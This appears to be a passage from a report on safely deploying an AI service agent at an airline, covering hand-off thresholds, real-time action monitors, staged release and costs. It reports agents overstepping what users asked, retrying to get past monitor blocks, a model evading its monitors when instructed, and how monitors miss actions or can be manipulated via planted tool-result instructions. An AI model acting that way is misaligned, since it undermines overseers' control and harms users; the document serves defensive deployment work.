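A hand-off replaces the risk of an error with the certain cost of a clerk's time. Let c be the agent's confidence that it will handle a case correctly, H the cost of having a person handle it, and L the loss from an error. If the agent goes ahead, the expected loss is (1 − c)L. Handing the case over costs H. The agent should therefore hand it over when

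(1 − c)L > H, or c < 1 − H/L.

If a clerk costs $6 per case and an error costs $120, the agent should hand over any case where its confidence is below 95%. The threshold rises to 99.5% if an error costs $1,200 and falls to 50% if it costs $12. The agent should therefore require much higher confidence to handle a family's trip to Australia than a seat change, because an error on the trip would cost more.

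This assumes that clerks make no mistakes. If a clerk gets 2% of cases wrong and each mistake costs $120, a hand-off costs $8.40 on average, and the threshold drops to 93%.

The rule works only if the agent's confidence is lower for the cases it will get wrong. Take 1,000 requests, of which an agent would get 900 right, and three ways its confidence might behave:

| The agent's confidence | Hand-offs | Errors left | Total cost |
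| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 54% on 200 requests and 99% on the other 800, both accurate | 200 | 8 | $2,160 |
| 90% on every request | 1,000 | 0 | $6,000 |
| Below 95% on a random 200 requests | 200 | 80 | $10,800 |

Without hand-offs, the 100 errors would cost $12,000. Good discrimination removes more than four-fifths of that cost. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every request hands everything to the clerks, so it saves the airline nothing. Random hand-offs cost $1,200 and prevent only 20 of the 100 errors. The most accurate agent in the Princeton tests was close to the random case, because its discrimination was little better than guessing.

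Until agents get better at telling their mistakes from their correct decisions, an airline can base many hand-offs to clerks on facts it can check. It might hand over every refund above $200, every passenger with two bookings to the same city, and every request that mentions a death. These rules will miss some errors and send clerks many easy cases, but they don't depend on the agent recognising its own mistakes.

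Some of the teams in Pan and colleagues' study have a second model rate each answer. They send low-rated answers to experts and also have people check a random sample of the high-rated ones. They need that sample to find out how often the model gives bad answers high ratings.

An agent can also give up too soon, like the experimental model at Keeta. *Think Before You Act* describes a checklist of steps the agent must try for each kind of problem before giving up. A separate reviewer checks whether the agent has tried them. For example, a telecom agent might have to guide a customer through the phone's settings before it may pass the case on.

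### Monitoring that can stop an action

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automatically monitoring an agent while it works, and halting it or calling in a person when something looks wrong. This can stop a wrong refund that a daily report would reveal too late. How much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes, whether its actions are reversible, and how freely it can choose and combine tools. The paper warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

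Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how to keep this cost down. Actions that can't do much harm, such as reading a file, run without a check. For the rest, a language model first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. It reasons through the case and decides again only if its first answer is to block.

Of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%. Adding the second check reduced this to 0.4%. If an agent takes 20 actions that need checking, and false alarms are independent, the quick check alone would interrupt 83% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.915^20), compared with about 8% for the two checks together.

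The second look also lets more real problems through. Across 52 agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the share that the monitor missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true figure could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some code hasn't agreed to have the code's history overwritten, and a passenger who asks an airline's agent to "sort out my trip" hasn't agreed to lose her return flight.

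Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the monitor so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also hides the results of tool calls, where an attacker might have planted instructions. This approach suits programming better than airline service. A monitor that receives "move booking 7F3K" but not the booking can't tell that the agent has picked the wrong trip. An airline would have to show the monitor the booking records and accept a somewhat higher risk of manipulation, or have ordinary code compare the dates.

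When the monitor blocks an action, the agent gets an explanation and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The limit matters because an agent may keep trying to get past a refusal. In an OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating nearly the same command, while GPT-6 Astra did it in none.

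Anthropic looked at sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those with the automatic monitor. This wasn't an experiment, and users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different jobs. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

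OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost". It also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when researchers instructed it to. Monitoring is therefore more reliable for catching unintentional mistakes, the airline's main worry, than for catching deliberate concealment.

### Releasing the airline's agent in stages

All of these safeguards can fail in ways that a test won't reveal, so the airline should find out how they work together while the agent still has little to do. Here is one possible schedule, with illustrative numbers, for an airline with 10,000 requests a week. An airline would set its own numbers based on its costs.

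| Stage | What the agent does | When it moves on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay | Works through 3,000 closed cases in a copy of the booking system | It makes no severe errors, and clerks have reviewed every case where its result differed from the original |
| Beside staff | For four weeks, proposes an action on live requests, which clerks handle as usual | Fewer than 2% of its proposals are wrong |
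| Small share | For eight weeks, handles 200 simple requests a week, with refunds of up to $50 each and $500 a day in total | Its error rate stays below 2%, with no severe errors |
| Expansion | Doubles its requests every four weeks and gains one new kind of action at a time | It stops or goes back a stage if errors rise |

In the replay stage, 3,000 cases without a severe error would show with 95% confidence that such errors affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar cases. Replay can't show how passengers would have reacted to the agent's messages. In the second stage, the clerks should make their own decision before they see the agent's proposal. Otherwise they may approve it as readily as the testers approved dangerous commands, and the airline would overestimate how often the agent is right.

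Once the agent acts alone, the limits have to hold even if it gets everything wrong. A limit of $500 a day caps refunds at $3,500 a week. A wrong flight change could cost more, so the agent moves passengers only if their old flight has at least ten free seats, which leaves room to move them back. It doesn't handle groups, children or bereavement fares.

The airline also has to decide in advance when to stop the agent. At a 2% error rate, 200 requests a week produce four errors on average. If the airline stops the agent whenever it makes nine or more errors in a week, it will do so needlessly about one week in fifty. If the error rate rises to 5%, this limit will stop the agent within a week about two times in three. Counting is too slow for the worst errors, so a single case of a passenger getting someone else's booking, or a child being booked on a different flight from her parents, should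 be enough to suspend that kind of action immediately.

To stop the agent, the airline can return it to proposing actions while clerks make the decisions, rather than switch it off. Passengers still get service, and the airline can find out what went wrong.

All this depends on finding the errors. In the third stage, clerks check each of the week's 200 requests the next day, which costs $1,000 a week at $5 per request. The agent saves about $980 a week, so the airline loses a little money before it pays for any mistakes. After the expansion, checking 200 randomly chosen requests a week still costs $1,000 but covers only 2% of the agent's work.

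A new model has to go through the replay stage again. Some teams in Pan and colleagues' study found that a newer model broke an agent that had worked well, so one kept its old models running alongside the new ones. Researchers at Princeton recommend that companies also set minimum scores for consistency and safety before release, and report incidents afterwards.

Public reporting gives airlines little useful information. The OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, summarises news coverage of a possible danger. A series of overpaid refunds would rarely make the news. Other airlines would learn more from a short report on which rule an agent misread, how long the mistake went unnoticed, and which safeguard should have stopped it.

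### What the safeguards cost together

An airline can compare the cost of its safeguards with the errors they prevent. Suppose an agent would get 970 of 1,000 requests right. Hand-offs send 150 requests to clerks, including half of the 30 the agent would have got wrong. Coded rules and a monitor then stop ten of the remaining 15 errors, but also block ten correct actions. Each success saves $5 and each error costs $120:

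| Per 1,000 requests | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successes without a clerk | 970 | 825 |
| Errors that reach passengers | 30 | 5 |
| Savings | $4,850 | $4,125 |
| Losses from errors | $3,600 | $600 |
| Monitoring and random checks | $0 | $150 |
| Net gain | $1,250 | $3,375 |

The safeguards reduce the savings by 15% but still make the agent nearly three times as profitable. They break even when an average error costs $35. Below that, the airline would do better without them. If each of the 170 passengers who now wait for a clerk would pay $5 to avoid the wait, the break-even point rises to $69.

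A slow release costs much more. At full scale, this agent would save the airline about $33,750 a week, so the twelve weeks in the second and third stages cost roughly $400,000 in lost savings. An agent that handled all 10,000 requests and misread one rule could lose $2 million in a week, as in the earlier example. The delay is worth it if it has more than a one-in-five chance of preventing such a loss. A company whose errors are cheap and easy to reverse could reasonably go much faster.

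Safeguards also affect how much an agent can learn. In the earlier example, a loss limit of €1,000 a week allowed the agent 200 live requests. A spending limit that cuts the average cost of an error from €100 to €25 gives the agent four times as much experience, or 800 requests, within the same loss limit.

Hand-offs limit what the agent learns, because they take away the hard cases it most needs. The airline can recover some of that learning by having the agent draft a solution before a clerk takes over, as Airbnb's system did for its support workers.
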